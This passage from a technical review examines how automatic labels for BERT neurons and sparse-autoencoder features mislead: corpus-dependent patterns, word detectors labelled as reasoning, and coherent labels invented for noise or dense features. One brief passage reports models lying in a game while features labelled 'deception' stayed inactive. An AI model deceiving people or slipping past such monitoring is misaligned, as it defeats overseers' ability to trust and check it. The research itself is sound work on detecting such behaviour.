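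- **Global concept:** sentences about mathematics become more common as one moves in the arrow's direction, wherever one starts.
- **Dataset-level concept:** they become more common in that direction, but only in the part of the map that one corpus occupies.
- **Local concept:** they form a cluster, and no direction leads steadily towards more of them.

A local concept can still produce a convincing set of ten top-activating sentences. If a cluster of sentences about mathematics lies at the edge of the dataset in activation space, a direction pointing towards that edge will have ten sentences about mathematics at the top, even if mathematics is no more common among moderately high activations than among low ones. In a corpus that occupies another part of the space, the top sentences for the same direction will come from a different cluster. Even a random direction has some sentences at the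 top, and if similar sentences lie close together, these will often come from one cluster.

Sentences from different corpora did occupy different parts of BERT's embedding space, and a linear classifier could usually identify which corpus a sentence came from. Bolukbasi and colleagues compared each neuron's top ten activations in one corpus with its top ten in another. In 62% of cases, all ten sentences from one corpus activated the neuron more strongly than any sentence from the other.

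The evidence for local clusters is less direct. Bolukbasi and colleagues measured how similar the top sentences were to each other and to their nearest neighbours in the corpus, then calculated how much the two distributions overlapped on a scale from 0 to 1. The overlap averaged 0.026 for sets with a pattern and 0.010 for sets without one, a statistically significant difference. They conclude that the patterns come mainly from local clusters. But the overlap is slight in both cases, and sentences that share a pattern would probably be more alike whatever the cause. They acknowledge that the measure alone can't distinguish a local concept from a global one, but argue that a global concept can't explain a pattern that changes from corpus to corpus.

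Unusual sentences also ranked near the top for many neurons. The 1% of Quora questions that were most distant from the rest filled 48% of all top-ten places. One question, about a lyric in a Dr. Dre song, was in the top ten for 56 neurons, and several neurons responded most strongly to nested quotation marks. The questions about songs may therefore reflect Quora's outliers more than they reflect neuron 221. However, the illusion persisted when the team left out the most distant 1% or 10% of questions.

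Annotator error also played some part. One annotator recorded 23 patterns for 40 directions, while another recorded 40 patterns for 25 directions. But error can't be the main cause, because both annotators agreed on a pattern in only 14% of the random sets. A single annotator would have found a pattern in about a third of those sets (14% plus half of 38%). That figure is more relevant to automatic labelling, which usually relies on one explainer.

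### How many patterns are global

Bolukbasi and colleagues also found some global concepts, using a method that doesn't rely on the top ten. They sorted each corpus into five equal bands by a neuron's activation. For 915 tokens that were common in all four corpora, they counted how often each token appeared in each band and checked whether the counts rose or fell steadily from band to band. If the order of the counts were random, this would happen 2/5! ≈ 1.7% of the time.

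In any single corpus, the counts rose or fell steadily for 23% to 30% of pairs of a neuron and a token. For about 1.6% of pairs, they rose steadily in all four corpora or fell steadily in all four. If the trends in different corpora were unrelated, that figure would be only about 0.06%, so some trends are global. But only 5% to 7% of the trends in a typical corpus held in all the others. The true share of global trends is probably higher, since one noisy count in one corpus is enough to make a global trend fail this test.

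The most widespread global trends involved quotation marks and common words such as "can", "is" and "are". Someone reading ten sentences about songs would rarely notice such words. A neuron could also combine several global concepts. Its top ten sentences might then include one or two about each concept and seem to have no pattern.

### From BERT to sparse autoencoders

The figures for BERT don't apply directly to current labels. BERT's neurons in this study are entries in the model's output for a sentence. Little in BERT's design gives any one entry a special role, so it isn't surprising that the neurons did no better than random directions. An SAE's directions are more likely to be special, because training selects them.

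A neuron in this study also has some value for every sentence, so every corpus has ten sentences that rank highest for it, whereas an SAE feature may not fire in a given corpus at all. The annotators saw only whole sentences, with no active tokens marked, and whole sentences can share many things by chance. A complete change of meaning between corpora is therefore probably less common for SAE features than for BERT's neurons.

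SAE labels still usually come from one corpus. For example, a Neuronpedia page labels one feature of an SAE for Llama 3.1 8B as the word "chat" in contexts related to chat services or technologies. The page draws on 24,576 excerpts of 128 tokens each from SlimPajama, a mostly English collection. In French, "chat" means "cat", and a reader would have to test the feature on French text to find out whether it fires there too.

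The corpus also influences which features an SAE learns. *SAEs are highly dataset dependent* compares two SAEs for the same small chat model, Qwen 1.5 0.5B Chat. Each has 32,768 features and was trained on 400 million tokens, one on chat conversations and the other on the Pile, a large public collection of web pages, books, code and papers. The table shows how much of the variance in the model's activations each SAE reproduced.

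| SAE trained on | Variance explained on chat | Variance explained on the Pile |
|---|---|---|
| Chat | 81.2% | 74.2% |
| The Pile | 75.4% | 80.8% |

The chat SAE and the Pile SAE each did about six percentage points worse on the other's training text. This is probably because an SAE has a limited number of features, and using one for a concept that is rare in its training text helps little. The chat SAE had a feature that seemed to fire mostly at the end of harmful requests, while the closest feature in the Pile SAE seemed to respond to harm in general. There was only one SAE of each kind, so some of the difference could be due to chance. *Teach Old SAEs New Domain Tricks with Boosting* (2025) reports that extra SAEs trained on specialised text learn features that are clearly separate from those of a general SAE.

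*Feature Drift* (Galichin, Korznikov et al., 2026) trained SAEs on web text for six models. The share of variance that the SAEs failed to explain was about 5% higher on chat text, and another 2–3% higher on versions of the models fine-tuned for chat. The increase was minimal for the Qwen2.5 models, perhaps because their original training included many conversations.

This shows that the SAEs fit chat text less well, but not that their labels are wrong there. In a second experiment, more relevant to labels, Galichin and colleagues ran the same text through the original and fine-tuned models and selected the tokens on which the models' activations differed most, roughly 13–17% of the total. On these tokens, 10% to 50% of the features active in either model were active in both. Each SAE keeps 100 features active per token, so the two models shared about 18 to 67 of them. A label written for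 the original model may therefore not describe when the feature fires in the chat version, even on identical text.

### Labels and features on new kinds of text

The feature for living rooms is based on one in *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (2025), which was labelled "mentions of living rooms". It detected the phrase "living room" in English texts with an AUC of 0.99, but when the researchers translated the texts into French, the AUC fell to 0.64. They then tested translations of the phrase into 15 languages, and the feature was more active on the English phrase than on any translation and did not fire on the French one at all. "The English phrase 'living room'" would have been a better label, but if an explainer is given only English examples, nothing in them shows that the language matters.

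The same paper reports a feature that detected texts about Italy with an AUC of 0.989 but was labeled "names of researchers and scientific authors". The paper simply classes the label as incorrect. The error may have occurred because the explainer's examples included many scientific papers with Italian authors. If so, examples from news or travel writing might have produced a better label.

Researchers sometimes label a feature with a concept because it performs well on a dataset about that concept. In *Do Sparse Autoencoders Generalize?*, Heindrich, Torr and colleagues (2025) tested how well this works for "answerability", or whether a question has an answer that the model could give. They searched Gemma 2 SAEs for features that separated answerable from unanswerable questions about short passages, and the best reached an accuracy of about 0.8. They also tested the top features on four other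 datasets. Several did well on equations with missing variables, and a few did well on a similar set of questions about passages and on questions about celebrities. The features performed poorly on yes-or-no questions.

Someone who labelled one of these features "unanswerable questions" after the first dataset would have expected it to work on all five. Heindrich and colleagues also found good features for some of the other datasets, but they were different features. Ordinary classifiers trained on the model's activations also gave very uneven results on the new datasets, so the poor transfer isn't unique to SAEs.

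Some labels also fit text outside the dataset they came from. *Toward Faithful Retrieval-Augmented Generation with Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) describes a feature in Llama 3.1 8B whose label concerns hallucination, meaning unsupported statements in a model's answers. The label came from a dataset built for studying hallucination, but it also fitted the examples in the SAE's training text that activated the feature most strongly. When GPT-5 used the label to predict the feature's activation on 24 new examples, its predictions had a correlation of 0.67 with the actual activations. Those examples came from the original dataset, though, so the correlation doesn't show how well the label predicts activation on other text.

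The evidence on whether SAE features in general transfer well to new kinds of data is mixed. In *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, classifiers built from SAE features often did worse than ordinary ones on eight datasets with altered text. But *Probing the Representational Power of Sparse Autoencoders in Vision Models* (2025) found that in image models, SAE features did better than the original activations on unfamiliar kinds of images. Both results concern how well features classify inputs, and a feature can transfer well even if its label is wrong.

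### What testing on several corpora repairs

Bolukbasi and colleagues recommend testing every interpretation on more than one dataset. This would have caught the label about songs for neuron 221 and the one about living rooms, if the second dataset had contained French.

An easier option is to use one mixed corpus. In *Interpreting Context Look-ups in Transformers*, Neo, Cohen and Barez (2024) argue that their use of the Pile may avoid the illusion. They studied neurons that promote a particular next word, and collected the 20 prompts that activated each neuron most strongly. All 50 sets they checked included prompts from at least two of the Pile's component datasets, and 46 included prompts from three or more. But a set can include two datasets and still have 19 of its 20 prompts from one of them. Neo and colleagues also note that the illusion could return if a neuron activates most strongly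 in only one kind of text.

The results for BERT suggest that the top ten examples from two combined corpora could often come entirely from one of them. In 62% of the comparisons, all the strongest sentences in one corpus activated the neuron more than any in the other. It is safer to collect examples from each corpus separately and test the label on each set.

Resampling one dataset is not a substitute for using other datasets. Yan, Oikarinen and Weng (2025), in *Faithful and Stable Neuron Explanations for Trustworthy Mechanistic Interpretability*, draw 100 random resamples of a set of images, label a neuron from each one, and return a set of likely labels. This shows how much a label depends on which images happen to be drawn, but if the original set contains no X-rays, none of the resamples will either.

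Yan and colleagues also prove limits on how far a label's measured score can be from its true one. For accuracy, with n inputs and |C| candidate labels, the error is at most

√( ln(2|C|/δ) / 2n )

for every candidate at once, with probability at least 1 − δ. With 10,000 inputs, 1,000 candidates and δ = 0.05, that is about 0.023. The proof assumes that the inputs are a random sample from the population of interest. For a label tested on English web text, the guarantee therefore covers similar English web text but not French novels or chat conversations.

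A label that fits in several corpora still may not describe something the model uses. A random direction can also have a pattern in each corpus, and if two corpora are similar, the pattern may well be the same in both. Agreement across corpora is more convincing when the corpora are very different and random directions rarely pass the same test.

Disagreement between datasets is also hard to interpret. The feature may be polysemantic, its meaning may depend on the document, or the patterns may be accidents of each corpus. A broader pattern may also cover them all. For example, all nine sentences that Bolukbasi and colleagues quote for neuron 221 contain a proper name. The label "sentences with proper names" would fit them, but also a huge number of other sentences in Wikipedia. A researcher could test this label by removing the names from the top sentences and adding names to sentences that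 activate the neuron weakly.

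## Surface tokens mistaken for meaning, and meaning for surface tokens

Certain words and concepts often appear together. Language models that reason step by step before answering tend to write "wait" when they drop one approach and try another, so most passages containing "wait" in their reasoning also contain backtracking. A feature that fires on these passages could be responding to the word or to the backtracking. An explainer can mistakenly name a high-level concept when the feature detects only a few words, or name a word when the feature responds to context, topic or spelling.

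*Beyond Token Scale* (Wang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) gives two sentences that separate the word "wait" from backtracking. "The route is blocked; let's return and try another" expresses backtracking without the word, while "Please wait by the entrance" uses the word without backtracking. The table adds two more sentences and shows when three possible features would fire.

| Text | Detects "wait" | Detects backtracking | Detects "wait" only when it marks backtracking |
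|---|---|---|---|
| "Wait, that road is closed, so take the other one" | yes | yes | yes |
| "Please wait by the entrance" | yes | no | no |
| "The route is blocked; let's return and try another" | no | yes | no |
| "The entrance is on the left" | no | no | no |

If the activating examples come from reasoning transcripts, nearly all of them will resemble the top row, while nearly all random non-activating texts will resemble the bottom row. The three features behave identically on both rows, so an explainer can't distinguish them from these examples and a scorer can't detect a wrong label.

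Suppose a feature fires on the word "wait" and is labelled "backtracking". In a set of reasoning transcripts, 1,000 passages contain backtracking. The word "wait" appears in 900 of those and in 50 other passages, so as a predictor of when the feature fires, the label has a precision of 0.90 and a recall of 0.95. In ordinary text, perhaps only 20 of 1,000 backtracking passages contain "wait", while 1,980 passages about things like queues and buses also contain it. The label's precision then falls to 0.02 and its recall to 0.01. Making the label broader or narrower would not help, because it describes a kind of reasoning and the feature responds to a word.

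### Missed spelling and missed context

Parkhamchuk and Payne found two labels of the opposite kind when they audited features of an SAE for Gemma 2 2B. One feature fires on tokens that end in "u", but its label was about "short substrings". Another fires on nouns related to television, but its label was about the preposition "on".

The label "short substrings" probably fits many tokens ending in "u", since tokens are often fragments of words, but it also fits a vast number of tokens with other endings. A person who saw the marked tokens in a column would probably notice the shared letter quickly. A language model, however, receives each token as an entry from a fixed vocabulary, and the entry for "menu" does not include its spelling. A model can often spell a common word when asked, because its training text contained enough information about spelling. But to find this pattern, it would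 have to recall the spelling of every marked token and compare the endings, without any hint that spelling matters.

The explainer may also split the text into tokens differently from the model under study. If a feature fires on the last token of a word and the pipeline puts brackets around that token, the explainer's tokenizer may split the word and brackets at other points. Parkhamchuk and Payne report that current models struggle to find character patterns from a few examples. Their labels came from Claude Haiku 4.5, one of Anthropic's smaller models, so a stronger explainer might have done better.

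A simple program could check for surface patterns by comparing the first letters, last letters, lengths and capitals of the marked tokens with those of all tokens in the corpus. If 2% of tokens end in "u", five random tokens would all end in "u" about three times in a billion. The explainer's prompt could include the result of this comparison along with the excerpts. This check might have improved the PRISM labels for the feature that probably detects the letters "ib".

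The label about "on" probably arose differently. Nouns related to television vary, but "on" appears beside many of them, as in "on television" or "on the show", so an explainer looking for one repeated word could pick "on". Sentences such as "the keys are on the table", and sentences about television without "on", would expose the mistake. Parkhamchuk and Payne built an agent that can write texts and run them through the model, and it correctly identified the television nouns.

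More generally, marked tokens can mislead because, by the middle layers, a model's representation of a token also contains information about earlier tokens. A feature can fire on "on" because of what came before it, but the brackets show only where it fired. A simple example is the neuron Huang and colleagues found that fires on only some uses of "most".

### How a few words become a concept

Many SAE features depend heavily on particular tokens. *Tokenized SAEs* (2025) reports that single tokens, without any context, activated 76% of the features in one SAE for GPT-2. Some of these features may still represent concepts, since a feature for cats should also fire on the word "cat" alone. But whenever a label names something more abstract than a word, the feature could plausibly be detecting just the word.

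To look for abstract features directly, Wang and colleagues sampled 1,000 features from an ordinary SAE for Qwen3.5-9B and had a language model read ten strongly activating passages for each. A feature passed if one semantic or functional concept fitted at least six of the ten passages and no surface rule, such as a fixed phrase or punctuation mark, was enough to explain the pattern. Only 17.2% passed. The other 82.8% included features with no clear pattern as well as word detectors.

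The explainer's instructions can push its labels towards concepts or towards words. Paulo and colleagues' pipeline puts brackets around the active tokens, which draws attention to words. When Wang and colleagues generated labels for a separate score, they asked for a topic, domain, style, intent or discourse function, and told the explainer not to search for a trigger token. They used the same prompt for ordinary SAEs and ones that encode whole passages so they could compare the two. With that prompt, an ordinary feature that fires on one word would tend to get a label about the subject of the passages containing that word.

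People can also infer meaning from surface tokens. In *I Have Covered All the Bases Here*, Galichin, Dontsov and colleagues (2026) observed that the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1 often writes words such as "perhaps", "however" and "alternatively". They chose ten words that seemed to indicate reasoning, then ranked the 65,536 features of an SAE by their activity from two tokens before each word to three tokens after. The ranking penalised features that responded to only a few of the ten words. After reading examples for the top 200 features, they kept 46 and described them as features for uncertainty, exploration and reflection.

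Those names may be accurate for some of the 46 features, but this procedure would also select a feature that only detects hedging words, because the examples came from reasoning transcripts, where such words and actual hesitation usually appear together.

A label may also fail to distinguish doing something from talking about it. In *The Secret Agenda*, DeLeeuw, Sharma and colleagues (2025) found that features with labels such as "deception and betrayal" were mostly inactive while models lied in a game. The results are preliminary and don't establish what the features detect, but a feature that detects text about deception wouldn't necessarily activate when a model lies.

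### Ma and colleagues' tests of reasoning features

*Do Sparse Autoencoders Identify Reasoning Features in Language Models?* (Ma, Liang and colleagues, 2026) is the most extensive test of such high-level names. Two of its authors, Ma and Sojoudi, also worked on the earlier near-miss tests for labels. It examines features that researchers would call "reasoning features" because they are more active on reasoning text than on other text.

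Ma and colleagues first selected features by comparing their activations on reasoning texts and ordinary texts. The reasoning texts came from two collections, one of hard mathematics problems and one of general questions, both with worked reasoning, and the comparison texts came from the Pile. They took 1,000 texts from each source, cut them to 64 tokens and recorded each feature's highest activation in each text. They then ranked the features by Cohen's d, the difference between the average activations on the two kinds of text divided by their pooled standard deviation, and kept the top 100. The average d of these features ranged from 0.68 to 1.04 across the main experiments, so they distinguished the two kinds of text fairly well.

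Mathematics problems and web pages differ in subject, vocabulary and tone as well as in reasoning. The two reasoning collections also led to different choices of features. In the Gemma 3 models, the two top-100 lists for a given layer shared only 11 to 32 features, although a general reasoning feature ought to appear in both.

Next, the team found the tokens with the highest average activation for each feature in the reasoning texts. They used eight methods to insert a few of these tokens into 64-token excerpts of ordinary text from the Pile. Some methods put three tokens at the start, scattered them through the text or replaced existing words with them. Others inserted two-word or three-word sequences, or a token with some of the words that usually come before it. A few added tokens don't turn ordinary text into reasoning, so a feature for reasoning should hardly respond.

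Most features responded. The main experiments tested 100 candidates in each of 14 configurations, which paired seven layers across three models with both reasoning collections. The table combines the results, using the most effective injection method for each feature.

| Effect of the injected tokens | Cohen's d | Share of the 1,400 candidates |
|---|---|---|
| Large | 0.8 or more | 44% |
| Medium | 0.5 to 0.8 | 12% |
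| Small | 0.2 to 0.5 | 18% |
| Negligible | below 0.2, or not significant | 26% |

For 22 of these configurations, the paper reports that between 45% and 90% of the candidates showed at least a small effect. The other eight extend this range slightly. The share was between 43% and 56% for two Gemma 2 models, 67% and 83% for Llama 3.1 8B, and 95% and 96% when the team ranked the features of one Gemma 3 layer by other measures.

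The last step dealt with features that barely responded to injection. Ma and colleagues took up to 20 from each configuration, or 248 in the main experiments. For each one, Gemini 3 Pro proposed a description of what the feature detects and wrote two kinds of counterexample:

- **False positives** are texts without reasoning that match the proposed description. One counted if the feature's activation exceeded half of its maximum on the reasoning texts.
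- **False negatives** are paraphrases of strongly activating reasoning texts that keep the meaning but change the wording. One counted if the activation stayed below 5% of that maximum.

Gemini wrote five candidates of each kind per round, for up to ten rounds, stopping early once it had three successes of each kind. It then classified none of the 248 features as genuine reasoning features, with high confidence for 236 of them. It also rejected all 126 features that the team tested in the additional configurations.

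One feature in Gemma 3 4B fired on a passage about multiplying 63 by 400, on another about calculating a length of time, and on instructions for wrapping plates "separately" and cups "individually". It barely fired when Gemini explained the arithmetic in other words. Gemini's final description of the feature was about words for handling things one by one. A second feature fired on a subtraction problem about stickers in which the speaker plans the first step. It also fired on a text about stocking an office break room that used the words "effectively", "comprehensively" and "thoroughly", but not on a plain account of the same subtraction.

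### Why sparsity might favour words

Ma and colleagues also offer a mathematical reason to expect features of this kind. They assume that a model's activation during reasoning has two parts. One is a cue, such as the presence of "wait", which always lies in the same direction. The other is everything that varies from one piece of reasoning to another, which spreads over many directions. SAE training penalizes every feature the SAE uses. The SAE can capture the cue with one feature, so the penalty for including it is small. Capturing the varied part would take many weakly active features, and the penalty for each one can outweigh its improvement to the reconstruction.

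Let b be the typical size of the varied part, n the number of directions it spreads over, and λ the strength of a penalty proportional to activation. Then the expected share of the varied part that survives, measured in squares, is at most

√(2/π) · e^(−u²/2) / u, where u = λ√n / (2b)

If λ is half of b, the limit is 48% for 16 directions and 1.4% for 100. A cue of size b would keep 56% of its squared size no matter how many directions the rest occupies.

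The theorem assumes that reasoning has no stable direction separate from the cue, which is close to assuming the conclusion. If backtracking had its own direction, an SAE could keep it as easily as the one for "wait". The theorem also covers only the best sparse code for a fixed set of directions, not how an SAE learns them. Ma and colleagues present it as motivation for their experiments, which seems appropriate.

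### Contrastive selection and written labels

The candidate features counted as reasoning features because of how the team selected them, and no explainer labeled them. The study therefore doesn't measure how often automatically generated labels mistake words for concepts, and the 45% to 90% is not an error rate for labels.

The lesson still applies to labels, because they are based on a similar inference from less evidence. Contrastive selection compares reasoning texts with other texts, while an explainer is usually given only activating examples. Both procedures need texts like those in the middle rows of the first table, which contain the word without the meaning (made by injection) or the meaning without the word (made by paraphrase).

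The same tests apply to written labels. For a label such as "expressions of uncertainty", a researcher could insert "perhaps" into recipes and timetables, and write hesitant passages without the usual hedging words. A high score on both would be much better evidence for the label than a high detection score on more transcripts.

### How much the tests establish

Ma and colleagues count a feature as a genuine reasoning feature only if it fires reliably on reasoning, does not fire on other text that merely contains phrases typical of reasoning, and keeps firing when the wording changes. This standard is strict, because a feature that responds partly to reasoning and partly to a phrase would fail it, although it might still be useful.

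The search for counterexamples is also demanding. Even if 90% of Gemini's attempts to write false positives for a feature failed, ten rounds of five attempts would have an 89% chance of producing at least three successes. But of the 153 features for which the paper gives the number of rounds, 75% took at most two, which means that at least three in ten attempts of each kind succeeded. So for most of these features, counterexamples were easy to find rather than rare.

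Some of the counterexamples are doubtful, however. One false positive tells hikers how to cross a mountain pass, first a ridge and then a glacier. Wang and colleagues count planning, which they define as organising actions towards a goal, as a kind of reasoning, so a planning feature would correctly fire there. Some paraphrases also lose the reasoning. In one activating text, the speaker considers how to answer a question about recent developments in AI, but the paraphrase only states that generative AI is advancing rapidly. Gemini both wrote the texts and made the final judgement, so it would have been useful for people to check a sample without knowing the activations.

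The injection results include small effects. If activations have bell-shaped distributions, a small effect (d = 0.2) means that a random text with injected tokens activates the feature more than a random untouched text 56% of the time, compared with 50% if injection had no effect. Counting only medium and large effects lowers the range in the main configurations from 45–90% to 29–75%. This matters most for the Gemma 2 models, where at most 8% of candidates showed a large effect. In the smaller model, only three of 200 did.

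Using the most effective of eight injection methods also inflates the results, but probably not by much. With 500 texts in each group, chance moves d by about 0.06, so picking the best of eight equally effective methods would add about 0.09 on average. That could move some features from negligible to small, but it can't explain a d of 0.8.

A bigger problem is that the team compared the injected texts only with untouched ones, so the effect includes any response to stray tokens in general. In the one configuration for which the paper compares methods, putting tokens at the start worked best for about 70% of features. A control with three unrelated tokens in the same place would show how much of the response depends on the particular words.

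In that configuration, injection raised the average activation from 417 to 550, close to the 558 for real reasoning texts. The median rose from 26 to 69, compared with 144 for reasoning texts. Injecting a few tokens therefore reproduced most of the difference in averages but only about a third of the difference in medians. The high starting average also shows that the candidates already activated substantially on ordinary text.

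Injection can show that certain words are enough to activate a feature, but not that the feature needs them. A feature could fire on "wait" and also on backtracking that uses none of the typical words. Testing paraphrases would reveal this, but Ma and colleagues wrote them only for features that had barely responded to injection. The 74% that did respond are therefore not pure reasoning features, but they could still respond to both the words and the reasoning.

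Steering, which adds a feature's direction to the model's activations as it writes, provides some evidence for the high-level names. When Galichin and colleagues amplified one feature they associated with uncertainty, accuracy on 30 competition mathematics problems rose from 53.3% to 66.7%, a gain of only four correct answers. That feature was among the most promising of the 46. On a larger set of problems, nine of the 46 improved accuracy by at least half a percentage point and eight reduced it by up to four points. *Controllable LLM Reasoning via Sparse Autoencoder-Based Steering* (2026) also used keywords for reasoning strategies to find features, and reports a gain of seven percentage points from using them to redirect a model's reasoning.

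These gains don't establish what the features detect. Ma and colleagues point out that amplifying a feature for "wait" could make the model write "wait" more often, and the model may then re-examine its work as it normally does after that word. Their own steering test on three features of Gemma 3 12B produced no gains. With one feature, accuracy on difficult multiple-choice science questions fell from 37.9% to 13.6%. That drop is too large to count as a minimal change, but it is only weak evidence about whether the feature represents reasoning.

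### Reasoning that no single feature represents

A model may represent reasoning internally even if no reasoning feature is found. Ma and colleagues accept that the information may be distributed over many features, or take a form that an SAE cannot isolate. *Thinking vs. NoThinking* (2026) supports the first possibility. In that study, suppressing any one of three highly active features disrupted a model's reasoning in a different way, and features involved in reasoning also affected the formatting of answers. If that is typical, "reasoning" would be a poor label for any one of these features, even though they all contribute to it.

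Wang and colleagues provide evidence that the activations contain this information. They trained SAEs on activations averaged over passages of 32 to 512 tokens, so that each feature had to describe a whole passage. In the simplest version, 34.8% of sampled features passed their test for a high-level concept, twice the share for the ordinary SAE. They then chose one backtracking feature from each SAE and tested it on 100 new passages that expressed backtracking without the usual words. The passage-level feature detected 66% of them. The features from two token-level SAEs each detected under 5%, about the false-alarm rate that the detection thresholds allowed on unrelated text.

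The comparison favours the passage-level SAE, because the rewriting removed the words that had activated the token-level features. No test removed the passage-level feature's own cues, so it might rely on some other regularity in passages about changed plans. But even without the familiar words, something in the averaged activations distinguished most of these passages from ordinary text. A label such as "backtracking" may therefore suit a passage-level feature better than the token-level feature that fires on "wait".

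## Coherent labels for noise, dense features and untrained networks

A feature that fires on the word "wait" at least has a pattern for the explainer to miss. Some features may have no pattern in the text at all, and the explainer will usually label them anyway. A coherent label can mislead in three quite different situations:

- A feature fires on unrelated texts, and the explainer names a theme that they don't share. The label is wrong, and no better one exists.
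- A feature tracks something real that is not a theme, such as the distance from the start of a paragraph. A label about the topic of the texts is wrong, but a correct description exists.
- A feature of an untrained network fires on one word, and its label names that word. The label is right, but the network has learned nothing.

Testing the labels on new text can expose the invented theme and the irrelevant topic, but it will not reveal any problem with the label for the untrained network.

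### Why a request for a theme produces one

*Capturing Polysemanticity with PRISM* prompts Gemini 1.5 Pro to describe "what the common pattern is" in a set of excerpts. One sentence of the prompt begins "If a recurring pattern or theme emerges", but there is no instruction for what to answer if none does. Gemini must also give "overarching concepts" rather than list the marked words or quote the texts. Such a concept has to be more general when the excerpts have less in common.

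The explainer can find a theme without making anything up, because broad themes fit many texts by chance. Suppose a theme such as "personal experience" fits 30% of web pages. It will fit at least six of ten random excerpts about 5% of the time. If the explainer can choose from 50 such themes, all independent of each other, the chance that at least one fits six or more excerpts is about 91%. With 40 excerpts, the chance that at least one of the 50 themes fits 60% or more of them is below 1%. Using more excerpts therefore helps, but only if the theme has to fit most of them.

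Language models may also tend to infer connections that the evidence doesn't support. Mai, Shao and colleagues (2026), in *Illusory Pattern Perception Drives Spurious Inference in Large Language Models*, gave nine language models and groups of 100 people three tasks adapted from psychology. In one task, the subjects read 18 good and 8 bad statements about one community and 9 good and 4 bad statements about another, then chose a teammate from one of the two. The proportion of good statements was the same for both, but most models chose the community with more statements significantly more than half the time, and more often than people did.

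Mai and colleagues interpret this as an illusory link between the larger group and good behaviour. However, choosing the larger group every time would be reasonable for someone who starts with no view about either group, because their best estimate of the share of good behaviour would be 19/28 ≈ 0.68 for the larger group and 10/15 ≈ 0.67 for the smaller one. In another task, which is closer to labelling, the subjects read about events that might be connected, and the models were more inclined than people to construct a causal story. None of the tasks involved features, so the study makes it more plausible that models invent themes when they label features, but doesn't show how common this is.

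To test the labelling process, Kopf and colleagues replaced the excerpts that strongly activated neurons in GPT-2 XL with random web text, assigned the texts to clusters at random and shuffled the marks on the tokens. Gemini labelled these clusters in the usual way, and the team scored the labels using the same method as for PRISM's.

| Excerpts shown to Gemini | Best of five labels (AUC) | Average label (AUC) |
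|---|---|---|
| Real clusters | 0.85 | 0.65 |
| Random sentences | 0.68 | 0.54 |

The 0.68 comes mostly from having five attempts, since the average of 0.54 is close to guessing. The check therefore shows that real clusters gave Gemini useful information. Kopf and colleagues expected Gemini to find no coherent description of the random clusters. The scores don't show whether they were right, because a label can be coherent and still predict nothing.

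A high score is also weak evidence for any single label. If the five scores for each neuron follow a bell curve, an average gap of 0.14 between their mean and the best implies a standard deviation of about 0.12. Nearly one in five labels written from random sentences would then score above 0.65, the average for labels written from real clusters.

### Letting the explainer answer "no pattern"

Human annotators have had this option for years. *A Practical Review of Mechanistic Interpretability for Transformer-Based Language Models* (2024) quotes instructions from 2022 in which Elhage and colleagues asked annotators to mark a neuron as interpretable if a single rule or category explained at least 80% of its strongest firings. The threshold matters as much as the option itself. In the example with 50 broad themes, the chance that some theme fits at least eight of ten random excerpts is about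 8%, compared with 91% for at least six.

There is little direct evidence on how well language models would use the same option when they write labels. Wang and colleagues had a model judge whether one concept fitted at least six of ten passages, and most features failed. So a model will reject many features when given a threshold, but this doesn't show that it rejects the right ones.

A better test would mix real features with sets of random excerpts, like those in the PRISM check, and count how often the explainer abstains on each, since it can err by inventing a label or by failing to label a meaningful feature. Suppose that 100 of 1,000 features have no pattern. An explainer that labels everything will produce 100 invented labels. One that abstains on 80% of the features without a pattern and on 5% of the others will produce 875 labels, of which 20 are invented, and leave 45 meaningful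 features without a label. Someone searching a database would probably be better served by the second explainer.

An answer of "no pattern" could also mean that the explainer missed the pattern. *Multi-shot AutoInterp* suggests that some features may seem uninterpretable only because human and automated explainers usually get a single attempt. Its agents form hypotheses about a feature, run experiments and refine the explanation over several rounds. An explainer with one attempt could easily have answered "no pattern" for the Gemma feature that fires on tokens ending in "u".

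### Dense features that have a function but no theme

Dense features fire on all kinds of text, so their activating examples can look like noise. Some researchers have added penalties to SAE training to get rid of them. Sun, Stolfo and colleagues (2025), in *Dense SAE Latents Are Features, Not Bugs*, argue that many dense features have real functions in the model and are not just a by-product of training.

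To test whether dense features reflect something in a model's activations, researchers took an SAE for Gemma 2 2B and removed from the activations the directions that its dense features covered. A new SAE trained on the remaining activations learned almost no dense features. When they instead removed the directions of the same number of ordinary features, dense features still appeared. The dense features therefore reflect something in the activations, but this doesn't show that the model uses it.

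Many dense features also come in pairs that point in nearly opposite directions. An SAE feature can't have a negative activation, so the SAE needs two features to represent a scale that runs both ways from zero. A label for one of them can describe only half of the scale.

Sun and colleagues identified several types of dense feature. One type, position features, tracks the distance from the start of the text, paragraph or sentence. They searched for these in 5,000 texts of 1,024 tokens each, and counted a feature if its rank correlation with one of these distances exceeded 0.4 in absolute value. Many pipelines cut excerpts to a few dozen tokens, so an explainer is unlikely to detect such a pattern. A 32-token excerpt doesn't show whether a token was the 50th or the 900th in its document.

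Other dense features influence how confident the model is. Researchers measure this with entropy, which is low when the model puts nearly all the probability on one next token and high when it spreads it over many. These features point largely in directions that have little direct effect on which token the model predicts. In layer 25, 0.4% of all features do so, compared with 40% of dense features.

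Removing one of these features, number 14325, changed the model's entropy far more than removing random features did. Freezing a step that rescales the activations made the change much smaller, so the feature seems to act through that step. Some other features in the group had almost no effect. The texts that activate these features and the tokens they promote are both hard to interpret, so giving the explainer a list of promoted tokens would not help much.

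Such a list would help with alphabet features, which raise or lower the probability of next tokens that begin with a certain letter. One of them is active on 16% of tokens, and 98 of the 100 tokens it affects most begin with "R". The team found 114 alphabet features in layer 25, of which 21 were dense. The letter belongs to the token that may come next, so bracketing the active token points the explainer to the wrong place.

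Sun and colleagues have explained less than half of the dense features. They suspect that some of the others are noisy mixtures of sparser features, and if so, a tidy label for one of these could well be made up. Their cut-offs for each type are also somewhat arbitrary, and a few features meet the criteria for two types. The results are a good reason not to assume that a dense feature is noise, but they don't justify assuming that it has a function.

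### A feature whose topic changes with the document

Some dense features in the middle layers stay active over long stretches of text and seem to follow whichever idea the text is about. Sun and colleagues call these context-binding features. In layer 12, features 7541 and 2009 form an opposite pair. In one text, feature 7541 seemed to track facts about a casino, while feature 2009 seemed to track the search for a buyer. In another, the topics were healthcare and a press conference.

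The team had Gemini 2.5 Flash label feature 7541 repeatedly, each time from five activating examples taken either from one document or from different documents. The table gives some of the labels, shortened.

| Examples from one document | Examples from different documents |
|---|---|
| The band Greta Van Fleet or their music | Lists of related items or concepts |
| The *Beautiful Creatures* book series | Defining a role, title or part of something |
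| Trauma and its impact on children's mental health | Being in control, leading or advancing |
| Totalitarian or authoritarian ideologies | Specific, identifiable entities or concepts |

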